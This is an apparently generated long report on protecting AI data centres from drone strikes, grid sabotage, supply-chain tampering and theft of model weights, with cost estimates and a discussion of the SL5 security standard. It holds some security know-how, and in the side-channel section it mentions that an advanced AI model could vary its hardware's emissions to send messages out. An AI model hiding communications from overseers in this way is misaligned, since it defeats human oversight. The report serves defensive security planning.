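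The largest project has probably changed the most. The UAE planned a 5-gigawatt campus on 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi. It will now probably become a network of sites around the country, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a September Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed sources. They expected the first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, to go ahead with extra protection against air attack. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus but had not signed a lease by mid-September. The war can't be the only reason, since OpenAI had already gone about nine months without signing when the war began.

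Ukrainian drones struck five Russian data centres between 8 and 18 October 2026, according to *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga*, an article in the Vietnamese regional newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh. Three belonged to the technology company Yandex, one was the data and AI centre of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and one served the social network VK. The strikes disrupted payments, taxi bookings and AI chatbots, and some courts postponed hearings because they could not access their records. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) notes that Russia's AI industry was already short of chips and electricity.

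Russia has attacked Ukrainian data centres too. *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication CNews, names at least seven that Russia's defence ministry said it had struck between September and 2 December. The ministry claimed all of them served Ukraine's armed forces or intelligence services. The article offers no independent evidence for this, but reports that several internet and hosting companies had trouble providing services afterwards.

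### The Gladstone estimate

These attacks required a state's arsenal, but some security experts think a much smaller operation could disable an AI data centre. In November 2024 Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government, visited a data centre that housed AI equipment for a major cloud company. They brought former special forces soldiers and intelligence professionals to look for weaknesses.

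One of the former soldiers estimated that a strike on a key component would cost less than $20,000 if the attacker already had the necessary parts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives a range of $20,000 to $30,000 for an attack that would put a $2 billion site out of service for more than six months. The downtime estimate comes from one person, the site's head of security, who answered, "A year? Six months at least."

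Harris and Harris removed the method from the public version, so outsiders can't check whether the attack would work or what it would cost. The budget also leaves out the attacker's skill, and the man who estimated the budget had wartime experience of such operations. Harris and Harris accept that special government powers could considerably shorten the wait for parts. They also quote a former special forces soldier who believed that simple, cheap additions to the site would block the cheapest forms of the attack. But the team found at least one other serious weakness, which they described only in general terms.

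Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, an article in TIME, adds that the Harris brothers had heard of a real attack on one component of a similar data centre, which would have shut the site down for months if it had succeeded. They gave no name or date, so the account is no easier to check than the estimate.

Even if the estimate is right, the attack would not destroy $2 billion of property. If the chips account for the same share of the cost as in Epoch AI's model, they are worth about $1.4 billion. Leaving them idle for six months of a five-year life would waste a tenth of that, about $140 million, which is more than 4,000 times the attacker's budget. Repairs and lost business would add to the loss. A six-month outage is plausible, since Amazon's repairs have taken longer, although Amazon faced heavier and repeated attacks.

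The most useful recommendation from Harris and Harris is that owners ask people who have carried out such operations to review the design before construction starts. A review costs far less than moving a substation, and Edouard Harris told TIME that without one, dozens of sites might be impossible to bring up to the necessary standard later.

### Location, distance and screening

Location comes first because the owner can't change it later. A site far from military bases and hostile borders is less likely to be damaged by attacks on other targets. The first phase of the UAE campus is close to an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has attacked. Building further away may mean a longer wait for power, and it doesn't protect a data centre that is itself the target. Secrecy helps only a little. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the UAE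 campus, although its location had not been public.

Inside the fence, open ground keeps vehicles and thrown objects away from the buildings and gives guards more time to respond to an intruder. A square campus 1 kilometre across needs almost twice as much land if the owner adds an empty strip 200 metres wide on every side. At an assumed $50,000 an acre, the extra land costs about $12 million, less than the owner of a site the size of New Carlisle would lose in one idle day. Open ground doesn't stop drones or protect a power line that crosses someone else's land.

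Chillers, transformers and generators stand outdoors, so they need their own protection. Walls and screens can hide them from the road and stop some thrown or falling objects, but a screen strong enough for one threat may be useless against a larger one. Chillers also need a free flow of air, so engineers have to check that a screen won't make them overheat on a hot day. Harris and Harris do not describe the additions they had in mind, so their report is not evidence that any particular screen works.

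An owner can also divide the outdoor equipment into groups separated by space or fire-resistant walls. If the site needs four groups of chillers and has five, it can lose any one and keep running, though this requires 25 per cent more equipment. The groups must have separate pipes, cables and controls, or a single failure could still stop them all. The arrangement works well against an accidental fire or a lone arsonist but may not survive several strikes at once.

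### Guards and fire compartments

Guards are the main defence against people who get over the fence. A post staffed day and night needs 168 hours a week, which means at least five people once holidays and sickness are included. Ten posts would take about 50 guards and cost about $4 million a year, if each guard costs the owner $80,000. A team of that size can stop a thief or delay a crowd until the police arrive, but it can't do much about a shot from outside the fence or a technician with a valid pass.

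Locked doors and passes let the owner limit each worker to the rooms their job requires and record every entry, so that investigators can later find out who was there. Harris and Harris found that protection was often uneven, with strict rules against photographing the computer halls but serious gaps elsewhere. They blame this partly on the lack of a common standard, because each data centre tends to follow whatever its customers' contracts require.

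Some fires will start anyway, so the building needs fire-resistant walls and doors that divide it into compartments and limit how far a fire spreads. If a site with $27 billion of computing equipment has ten equal compartments, a fire that stays inside one can destroy at most $2.7 billion of it. The walls are harder to build in an AI data centre than in an ordinary one because thousands of cables connect the racks, and workers have to seal every opening a cable passes through.

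The AWS fires also suggest giving each compartment its own power switches and limiting water damage. Firefighters in the UAE cut the power to a whole facility, including its generators. With separate switches outside the area likely to burn, firefighters may be able to make one compartment safe while the others keep running. Drains, waterproof floors and sprinklers that open only near the fire reduce water damage. Gas can put out a fire without wetting the chips, but only in a closed room, so it may fail if an explosion has opened a wall.

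### Detecting drones and bringing them down

Radar, cameras, microphones and radio receivers can detect drones, but each misses some. A small drone can look like a bird on radar, cameras need a clear view, and a radio receiver will not detect a drone that flies a programmed route without a radio link to its pilot. Owners who want good coverage therefore have to buy several kinds of sensor and pay people to monitor them.

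Detection gives little warning. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 3 kilometres in two and a half minutes. That is long enough to call staff indoors and alert the police, but the police will rarely arrive in time. Recordings may later help investigators trace the attacker. Harris and Harris consider this an important aim in itself, since a government can threaten to retaliate only if it can establish who was responsible.

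Private owners in the United States generally can't legally shoot down a drone. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and anyone who destroys one without legal authority risks up to 20 years in prison. Federal law also bans private radio jammers. Using a detector that reads the messages between a drone and its pilot may break wiretapping laws. Radar and cameras don't raise this problem, although radar needs a radio licence.

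Until December 2025, only a few federal departments had clear authority to bring down threatening drones in the United States, and only to protect certain sites and events. That month Congress extended this authority to state and local police and prison services through the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence law. Officers first need federal training and approved equipment. The act gave no such power to private companies or their guards, so a data centre owner has to ask the local police whether they have trained officers and could protect the site.

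Each European country makes its own rules on using force against drones, and most allow only the police and armed forces to do it. Several governments have been trying to widen those powers. In autumn 2025 the German cabinet approved bills to let the federal police and the armed forces bring down dangerous drones, and the British government announced plans to let soldiers do the same near military bases. Neither proposal extended the power to private companies. European Union countries can also ban drone flights over sensitive sites, and a site's owner can ask for a ban. A ban keeps hobbyists away, which makes any remaining drone more suspicious, but an attacker will ignore it.

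A government can go further if it considers a site important enough. The UAE's revised plans include electronic jamming and interceptors for drones and missiles, according to The Straits Times. These could stop attacks that private guards could not, but enough drones can overwhelm any air defence, and falling wreckage from an intercepted drone can still cause damage. The government may also need the same interceptors to defend airports and cities.

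### Burial and dispersal

An underground building is much harder to damage from the air. UAE officials are considering putting some of the new sites underground, and may store the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Companies in the United States, China and Europe already run data centres in old mines, bunkers and caves. But the chillers still have to release heat outdoors, and power has to come from the surface, so an attacker may be able to stop a buried data centre without reaching it.

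Nobody has published the cost of burying a gigawatt of AI equipment, and Reuters could not establish how the UAE's changes would affect its budget. If burial doubled the $12 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and utility works in Epoch AI's model, the total cost would rise by about a third, to $50 billion. Burial would also take longer, and the delay may matter more to an AI company than the added cost.

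Dispersal lets work continue when some buildings fail, but it requires spare capacity. To keep all the capacity it needs after losing one of *n* equal sites, a company must build *n*/(*n* − 1) times that amount. This means 100 per cent extra with two sites, 25 per cent with five and about 11 per cent with ten. Surviving more losses is expensive. Drones disabled two out of three zones in the UAE, and a company that wants to keep its full capacity after losing that share of its sites must build three times what it needs.

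This defence helped Yandex in October, when drones struck three of its data centres in four days. Yandex restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving them to other sites in Russia. But the first data centre hit held two of the company's three supercomputers, and work that needs such machines is much harder to move. Experts warned that rebuilding the damaged sites could take months or years.

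Each additional site also needs its own guards, power and network links, and may hold another copy of the model weights. Spreading out does not help much if one enemy can reach every site. The UAE's new sites would be safer from a single strike than one large campus, but they would all remain within range of the drones and missiles that Iran has already used against the country. To keep operating through a longer war, their owners would also need computing capacity and copies of their work outside the region.

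## Protecting power, cooling and the supply of spare parts

A data centre whose buildings survive an attack can still stop working if it loses electricity or cooling water, or can't replace a broken part. All of these supplies come from outside the site, and the electricity often arrives through substations and power lines that the data centre's owner neither controls nor guards. An attacker can damage them without entering the site, and may not even know that the data centre depends on them.

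Backup power is little help if the site loses its own large transformers, which can take more than two years to replace.

### Arson on Berlin's power cables

On 3 January 2026 arsonists set fire to a cable bridge near the Lichterfelde power station in south-west Berlin. They destroyed or damaged five high-voltage and ten medium-voltage cables, according to heise online's *Vulkangruppe claims responsibility for Berlin power outage*. About 45,000 households and more than 2,200 businesses lost power, and engineers completed a temporary repair on 7 January. *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, calls the outage the city's longest since 1945.

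Vulkangruppe, the group behind the 2024 attack on Tesla's power supply, claimed responsibility online for an attack on energy infrastructure. It blamed AI and data centres for an "insatiable" demand for energy and urged others to sabotage data centres, chip makers and their suppliers, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* (2026). The authorities considered the claim genuine, but people who said they had founded the group then disowned the attack, and nobody could verify who they were either. German security services thought it unlikely that a foreign state was involved. In July, Mandurino's *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (2026) cited a newspaper report that federal police had identified suspects.

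The fire does not seem to have stopped any large data centre. BeBeez's *Activists responsible for Berlin power cuts cite data centers in pamphlet* (2026), a reprint of a DCD article, found no major reports of interruptions, and the operator NorthC said it was unaffected. The case shows that some saboteurs attack the grid partly because they object to data centres, but most of the people they harmed were residents who lost heating in midwinter.

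An earlier fire was aimed more directly at technology companies. On 9 September 2025, arsonists cut power to about 50,000 households and 2,000 businesses in south-east Berlin. People claiming responsibility said in a letter that their target was the Adlershof technology park, with its computing, robotics and research firms, according to *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa. Mandurino gives a damage estimate of up to €70 million.

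Larger disruptions do not always cause blackouts. On 1 September 2026, suspected sabotage near a substation in the Rhineland disconnected five power-plant units with a combined capacity of 4.2 gigawatts, but consumers kept their supply. The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* explains that Europe's transmission grid follows the N-1 rule, under which it must be able to lose any one line, transformer or generating unit without a blackout. In Berlin, the arsonists damaged 15 cables on a single bridge, and the local network had no other route with enough capacity. A data centre's owner therefore needs to know the route of the last few kilometres of its supply, even if the national grid is strong.

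Investigators of the September attacks at first considered both a foreign state and left-wing extremists as possible culprits. By 10 September police had arrested a 48-year-old man who had claimed responsibility for attacks on the grid, and federal prosecutors had taken over the investigation, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundesanwaltschaft übernimmt Ermittlungen zu Strom-Sabotage* (2026).

### Accidents at substations

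Accidents provide the clearest evidence that damage outside a data centre's site can affect it. In March 2025 a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. The transformer next to it switched off soon afterwards, which also disconnected the third, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. More than 71,000 customers lost power and Heathrow Airport closed. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that three data centres had lost their grid supply but kept working on backup generators.

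A Yandex data centre near Moscow had a worse outcome that month. It had two independent power lines, but both came from the same substation, and a failure there caused the first outage of its kind in the data centre's 15-year history. DCD's *Yandex data center experienced major outage caused by support substation* attributes this account to the company. The second line protected the site against damage to the first, but not against a failure at the substation that supplied both.

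### Why data centres in Virginia left the grid

In July 2024, a fault in Virginia took about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load off the grid. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, an investigation by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that the data centres' own protective equipment had switched them to backup power. The electricity company had not disconnected any of the load.

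A device that protects the line from lightning had failed. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to turn the line back on, which caused six short faults in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but each time the voltage nearby dropped to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

When grid voltage drops, data centres can switch to the batteries in their uninterruptible power supply (UPS). Many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, but some count the drops and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, stay on backup until a technician reconnects them. In one incident, data centres drawing about 1,260 megawatts disconnected at the third drop and did not return to the grid for hours.

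A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure on another line in Virginia led data centres to disconnect 2,970 megawatts of load from the grid. This raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect. Total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, two and a half times as much as in 2024, according to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States. PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes and reported no serious effect on reliability.

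If the grid had stayed down for days after either accident, all of these data centres would have needed diesel at the same time.

Owners can change their sites' settings to make it less likely that many switch to backup together. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at AWS, blames companies for copying one design from campus to campus, which makes the sites react alike. He recommends that owners stop using the counting scheme and match their settings to the way the local utility restores its lines. This lets a disturbance reach further into the building, which some existing equipment can't tolerate. American regulators have ordered NERC to write binding standards for data centres, but PJM doesn't expect the rules on riding through voltage drops until 2027.

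### Cooling and water

Pumps and chillers also need backup power because, as NERC notes, cooling equipment is sensitive to voltage drops. A site with enough battery power for its chips may still have to shut them down if its pumps stop.

A fault in the power supply to cooling equipment can also disrupt power to the computers. In February 2026, a short circuit in cables feeding the cooling equipment of Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, produced a current of more than 10,000 amperes. This triggered the protection in the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and disrupted an entire cloud region, according to Nebius' *Incident post mortem analysis eu-north-1 service disruption* (2026). Separate circuits, with protection that disconnects only the faulty part, make such failures less likely.

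Sites with evaporative towers also need a lot of water. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a 1-gigawatt site that got rid of all its heat this way would evaporate about 36 million litres a day, enough to fill 14 Olympic swimming pools. A tank for a few hours' supply is practical, but one for a week's supply would be enormous. Chillers cooled only by air avoid the problem, although they use more electricity, especially in hot weather. An owner who keeps the towers can ask for a second water source or install enough air-cooled equipment to run part of the site.

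### How long replacements take

Most available figures on lead times come from Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy that surveys the American market. Its *Mind the gap* gives averages for the second quarter of 2025, and ColoradoBiz and pv magazine (2026) report newer figures.

| Equipment | Use at a data centre | Lead time | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformer | Lowers the voltage of the grid supply | 128 weeks on average | Second quarter of 2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
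| Highest-capacity transformers | Connect very large sites | Up to four years | May 2026 | pv magazine |
| Generator step-up transformer | Connects a power plant to the high-voltage network | 143 weeks on average | Second quarter of 2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Generator step-up transformer | The same | More than 160 weeks | First quarter of 2026 | ColoradoBiz |
| Switchgear | Connects and interrupts circuits | 44 weeks on average | Second quarter of 2025 | Wood Mackenzie |

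The 128-week average in Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) groups transformers by type, not voltage, so a buyer of an unusually large one may wait much longer. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lower figures, with waits of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. Generators are scarce too, and in 2025 buyers often waited a year or more for a large diesel generator and several years for a large gas turbine.

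Manufacturers design large transformers for each project and test them individually, so factories can't simply produce more of the same model, as the trade fair CWIEME Berlin explains. Demand has also grown much faster than production. Power Magazine cites an estimate that American supply of power transformers would fall 30 per cent short of demand in 2025. The United States imports roughly 80 per cent of its large power transformers, and only one American company makes the special steel for their cores, according to *Power transformer lead times hit record* (2026), a blog post that gives no source for either claim.

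These waits are partly why Gladstone AI's advisers thought a cheap attack could close a site for six months or more. The waits also let an attacker cause harm by interfering with a delivery, without damaging anything.

### Withheld deliveries

A state could order its manufacturers not to supply a rival's data centres, or a supplier could quietly delay an order. The delay would be harder to detect than a ban, because a buyer who already expects to wait two and a half years can't easily tell sabotage from an ordinary shortage. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that drew on advice from 21 security experts, warns that AI data centres' dependence on Chinese components gives China this kind of power over them.

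The threat of an export ban is credible, because China has restricted exports of several minerals used in electronics since 2023. But no investigator has publicly documented a case of a government withholding transformers or switchgear to stop an AI data centre. A ban would do the most harm to sites under construction, since a working site with spare parts in storage would be unaffected until something broke.

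### Claims about altered equipment

Someone with access to equipment before delivery could weaken a part so that it fails early, or add a hidden way to control it. IAPS lists power systems, cooling systems and cables among the equipment an attacker could alter. It considers Chinese-made parts especially risky but describes no confirmed case of tampering.

The best-known claim of tampering with a transformer concerns one made by the Chinese company Jiangsu Huapeng, which American officials seized on its arrival in Texas in 2019 and took to a government laboratory. The Wall Street Journal revealed the seizure in 2020. People have since claimed that the laboratory found a hidden device, but the government has never published its findings. The seizure alone does not prove tampering, though it shows that officials were worried about it.

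In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Inverters convert direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. A radio inside one could bypass the owner's firewall. But Reuters relied on two unnamed people and could not establish how many units the experts had examined. Nobody has published details of the devices or shown that their makers meant to misuse them. A manufacturer may carelessly leave a radio out of the documentation, or install one for maintenance.

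Reuters reported that somebody in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers. Many inverters have an ordinary internet connection through which the maker sends updates, so such a shutdown doesn't require a hidden device. Owners should therefore worry about both documented remote access and hidden devices.

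The evidence for hacking is much stronger. In August 2026 American authorities disrupted a campaign by China-backed hackers who had spent years targeting power companies, the Department of Energy and other organisations. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) bases this account on court records. The hackers worked through compromised internet-connected devices, so the case supports spending on network security but does not confirm the stories about altered transformers and inverters.

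| Claim | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China-backed hackers targeted American power companies | Court records | Documented by investigators |
| Officials seized a Chinese transformer | Press reports; no published test results | Seizure reported, tampering only asserted |
| Chinese inverters contained undocumented radios | Two unnamed people, cited by Reuters | Asserted, with no published inspection |
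| Somebody in China remotely disabled inverters | Reuters report of a commercial dispute | Reported, with no public evidence of sabotage by a state |

*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) concludes from simulations and experiments that computing work could disturb a data centre's local power supply even if no hardware is faulty.

### A second feed, generators and fuel

A second grid connection is useful only if no single fault can cut both. The owner should ask the utility to trace both routes back until they meet, and to identify every substation, bridge, trench and control system they share. Two lines from different substations would have kept the Yandex site connected. Such lines cost more and may take years to build, so the owner should ask for them before choosing a site.

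On-site generation usually protects a site better than a third power line because it adds a different kind of supply. A gas-fired plant can keep running after a fire at the substation, and the grid can take over if the gas pipeline fails. But if the plant feeds a high-voltage network, it needs its own large transformers, which have some of the longest lead times in the table.

Even where air-pollution rules allow it, running a whole AI campus on diesel takes a great deal of fuel. A generator burns about 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour, so a 1-gigawatt site would need about 6.5 million litres a day. At 30,000 litres per tanker, that is 216 deliveries a day, or about one every seven minutes. Running the site through an outage as long as Berlin's would take roughly 26 million litres.

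A better plan is to decide in advance what must keep running. If storage, network equipment, security systems and a small inference service need 50 megawatts, their generators would burn about 11 tankers of diesel a day. The rest of the site could save checkpoints and shut down in an orderly way. Fuel contracts should name a supplier outside the likely blackout area, since hospitals and neighbouring data centres will want the local supply. Staff also have to test the generators under full load and check the stored diesel, which deteriorates with age.

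### How many spare transformers to keep

Suppose a site has ten identical transformers and needs nine to run at full capacity. If one fails, the site can still run at full capacity. If a fire destroys three, the site can run at only 78 per cent of capacity until replacements arrive. If the owner has two spares in storage, the site can return to full capacity once engineers have installed them.

| Transformers lost | No spares | One spare | Two spares |
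|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 78% | 89% | 100% |
| 4 | 67% | 78% | 89% |

Spare transformers are cheap compared with the equipment they keep running. A site the size of New Carlisle loses about $15 million for each day it is fully idle, so leaving 22 per cent of its computing equipment idle costs about $3.3 million a day, or nearly $3 billion over a 128-week wait. Assuming a transformer costs $5 million, two spares cost about as much as three days of that loss. They would be worth buying even if the chance of ever needing both were only about one in 300.

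The true loss would probably be smaller. The owner might pay another customer for an earlier place in the queue, run the remaining transformers slightly above their normal rating in cold weather, or move some chips elsewhere. But even if these measures cut the loss by 90 per cent, it would still be about 30 times the price of the spares.

The owner must store spare transformers far enough from the working ones that the same fire can't reach both, and must be able to move them. A large transformer can weigh more than 100 tonnes, so moving one requires a crane, a suitable vehicle and a route whose bridges can carry the load. Switchgear, pumps and control equipment need the same planning, because new transformers are useless without switchgear to connect them.

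Owners can reduce the cost of spare transformers by sharing them. If ten sites each have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of needing two spares, a common pool of two would be too small in only about one year in 230, and each owner would pay for a fifth of a transformer instead of two. American electricity companies have had such an agreement since 2006. It obliges members to sell spares to one another after a terrorist attack. A pool works less well if a state attacks several members at once, so owners who fear this need some spares of their own. Members also have to agree on voltages and sizes before they order, because a custom-built transformer may not fit another site.

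### Choosing suppliers and testing equipment

A list of approved suppliers lets an owner check who makes each part, where the factory is and who can change the software after delivery. Buying from two makers limits the harm if one stops deliveries or its products have a hidden flaw. Spares from one maker may not fit the other's equipment, so owners can write a common specification for voltage, size and connections and ask both makers to meet it.

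Acceptance tests check that equipment works as the contract requires. Engineers usually measure a transformer's electrical performance at the factory and check for transport damage when it arrives. These tests are good at finding poor workmanship but may miss a deliberately hidden function. For anything with electronics, inspectors should also compare the parts with the approved drawings, look for undocumented radios and check that the software is the version the maker released. They should then remove any remote connection the site does not need.

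No test can prove that a complicated device is safe, and a later software update can change a device that passed. Owners should keep control equipment off the internet, approve each update and make sure pumps and breakers can be run by hand. Shortages make all of these precautions harder to follow. A company that has waited more than two years for a transformer will be tempted to accept it without a full inspection, or to buy one from a dealer it doesn't know. A tested spare in storage makes that temptation easier to resist.

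## Stopping theft of models through the building, the hardware and the staff

A spy might target an AI data centre for the model weights, the research methods behind them, or the data that users send to the model. Hackers can try to steal all of these over the internet, but a state can also go through the building, the hardware or the staff. According to Perrigo, Gladstone AI concluded in 2025 that neither existing data centres nor AI companies could stop a leading state from stealing weights.

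A thief who copies the weights can use the model at once, provided they have the chips to run it. A stolen research method takes computing power, data and engineers to exploit, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival who had learned this technique before it was published could have made all its own models much more useful.

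User data is the easiest of the three to exploit because a spy can read it without chips or engineers. It includes the source code, contracts and medical records that people paste into AI services.

The secrets also differ greatly in size. The example model's weights fill 1 terabyte. Everything one person types in a year might come to a million tokens, or about 4 megabytes, and a research method may fit into a few sentences. Defences that rely on the weights being large therefore do little to protect the other two.

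### Staff and contractors

Intelligence services bribe, blackmail or befriend people who already work at a company, or get their own people hired. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying confidential files about the company's AI data centres to a personal account while he secretly worked with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned the engineer's pass at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work when he was in China.

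The main countermeasure is to limit what any one person can do alone. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is in a protected area, and two people to approve any sensitive operation on the model weights. A company can enforce the second rule by splitting a cryptographic key between the two approvers, so that neither half works without the other.

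Two spies could still be paired with each other, so companies should change the pairs often. If two of 50 authorised employees were spies, random pairing would put them together on average once in 1,225 shifts, or about once a year at three shifts a day. Companies therefore still need logs and cameras to record what each pair does.

Contractors are harder to check than employees, and they have good reasons to enter the building and carry equipment in and out. Under the standard, anyone without the highest staff clearance, including the chip maker's technicians, needs a cleared escort at all times. Broken storage drives need similar care because they may still hold readable data. Owners can encrypt everything on the drives and destroy broken ones on site, but destroying them means giving up the refund that some manufacturers offer for returned parts.

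### Altered parts and management chips

A server passes through many factories and warehouses before it reaches a data centre, and somebody could alter it on the way. The most serious case is a change to the chip itself during manufacture, which could bypass every other protection. The best-known public claim, reported by Bloomberg Businessweek in 2018, was that Chinese agents had used a simpler method, adding tiny chips to server boards made by the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

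Buyers can X-ray parts, test them electrically and compare them with approved designs. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also calls for contracts that bind subcontractors to the same security rules as the main supplier. It calls for buyers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, mainly to check that the security features work.

Sampling is good at finding a fault that affects every chip, but poor at finding a few altered ones. If a spy has altered 10 servers in a delivery of 10,000, a random check of 100 has less than a 10 per cent chance of finding any of them. The buyer would have to inspect about 2,600 to raise the chance to 95 per cent. A cheaper precaution is to place the servers at random, so that a spy can't predict which ones will hold the weights.

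Engineers worry particularly about the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on a server's main circuit board. It runs even when the server is off, and lets technicians remotely restart the server, see its screen and replace its firmware. A spy who controls a BMC can bypass the server's ordinary security software, and a saboteur who controls many BMCs could shut down thousands of servers.

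One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, designs most of the world's baseboard management controllers (BMCs), the chips used to manage servers remotely. Many server makers also buy BMC software from the same few suppliers. A flaw in a common chip or program could therefore expose most of a data centre's servers at once, even if they came from several brands. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in widely used BMC software to its list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Owners can reduce the risk by putting the BMCs on a separate network with no route to the internet, accepting only software that the maker has cryptographically signed, and turning off functions they don't use.

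### Leaked emissions and tapped fibre

Computers leak information through side channels such as radio emissions and changes in power use, which a spy may be able to read without touching the machine. Most side channels carry very little data, so they threaten small secrets far more than large ones. At one bit a second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about four minutes, but a 1 TB model would take some 250,000 years. The key may still be enough to obtain the model if the spy already has an encrypted copy of the weights.

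Metal shielding around a room or rack blocks radio emissions, and filters on the power supply hide changes in the computers' demand. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires shielded racks for the systems that run the most sensitive models. These racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, across a wide range of frequencies. The standard also mentions the possibility that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out.

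Experts disagree about whether shielding and soundproofing are worth the money. At the workshop Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held, some specialists in ordinary cybersecurity questioned the need for them, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential against states. Former intelligence officers may know of attacks that never became public, but outsiders can't easily check a view based on secret evidence. A company that mainly fears criminals can reasonably leave shielding until later, although it is much harder to add to a finished building.

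A spy who reaches a fibre cable can copy some of the light in it without interrupting the link. Encryption makes the copy unreadable unless the equipment has a hidden flaw or the spy has the key. Spies may also store encrypted data in the hope that future quantum computers can decrypt it, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend encryption designed to resist such computers at the higher security levels. Even then, a spy can see when data moves and how much.

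The standard requires links between protected buildings to use at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers. If each device has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw that a spy can exploit, the chance that both do is one in 400. The chance is higher if both manufacturers use the same faulty software or method. The second device makes the link less reliable, because the link fails if either device does. If each is out of action for 9 hours a year, the link will be interrupted for up to 18 hours a year. The standard leaves open how to provide backup devices without weakening the protection.

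### The isolated network in the SL5 standard

The common security standards for data centres do not deal with most of this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first draft is dated March 2026, is an attempt to fill this gap. The group behind it includes security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and former officials. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on work they must start years in advance.

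The design centres on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Researchers use it to develop, train and run their most sensitive models. It can connect several buildings, including offices in other cities, but every place with access to it must meet the same physical security rules.

Within this network, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks for the machines that need direct access to them. Only software that has passed tests and carries a valid cryptographic signature can run there. Researchers can't write and run code directly in an enclave, so they do most of their experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. This slows their work, but it prevents a hacker who breaks into a researcher's workstation from immediately reaching the weights.

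Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and companies may not connect enclaves to each other directly. They must use encrypted drives for large transfers between enclaves. A courier who takes ten hours to deliver a 1 TB drive still moves data at an average of 220 Mbit/s. But training across several sites normally requires constant communication, and according to the standard, such training may be impossible under this rule. An owner who wants an up-to-date checkpoint in another region in case of fire or war will also have to send drives there regularly.

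The rooms follow ICD 705, the American intelligence agencies' rules for places where people handle highly classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that keeps in sound and radio signals. Windows and wireless devices are banned. Staff enter through a small space between two locked doors, which stops people from following someone else in or using a borrowed pass. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the classified information is stored. Even encrypted enclave traffic must run through hardened, alarmed conduits when it leaves the protected area, which is stricter than the usual government rule.

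Companies may put off building such rooms, even though adding them later is harder, because they would not suffer all the harm from a theft. IAPS notes that a theft would also harm national security and other companies.

The draft leaves open whether encryption can adequately protect a long-distance link against the most capable states, and how to recognise outside data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. The company's own security chief would certify the rooms, which may provide less assurance than a government inspection.

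### A hard limit on outgoing data

The standard's last defence is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. If every other protection fails and nobody notices the thief, the limit still determines how long the theft takes. Sending *S* bits through a link of *B* bits a second takes *S*/*B* seconds. The table applies this to the 1 TB model and shows how many tokens of text the same link can carry at 4 bytes per token.

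| Limit on outgoing data | Time for the whole model to leave | Text the link can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 310 million tokens a second |
| 320 Mbit/s | 7 hours | 10 million tokens a second |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 310,000 tokens a second |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 31,000 tokens a second |

Limiting a site's outgoing data to 1 Mbit/s gives security staff three months to discover a theft before the whole model is out. But a busy inference site needs 320 Mbit/s just to send its answers, and at that rate a thief could copy out the model in seven hours. With a limit of 10 Mbit/s, the theft would take nine days, but the site could serve only about 1/32 as many users.

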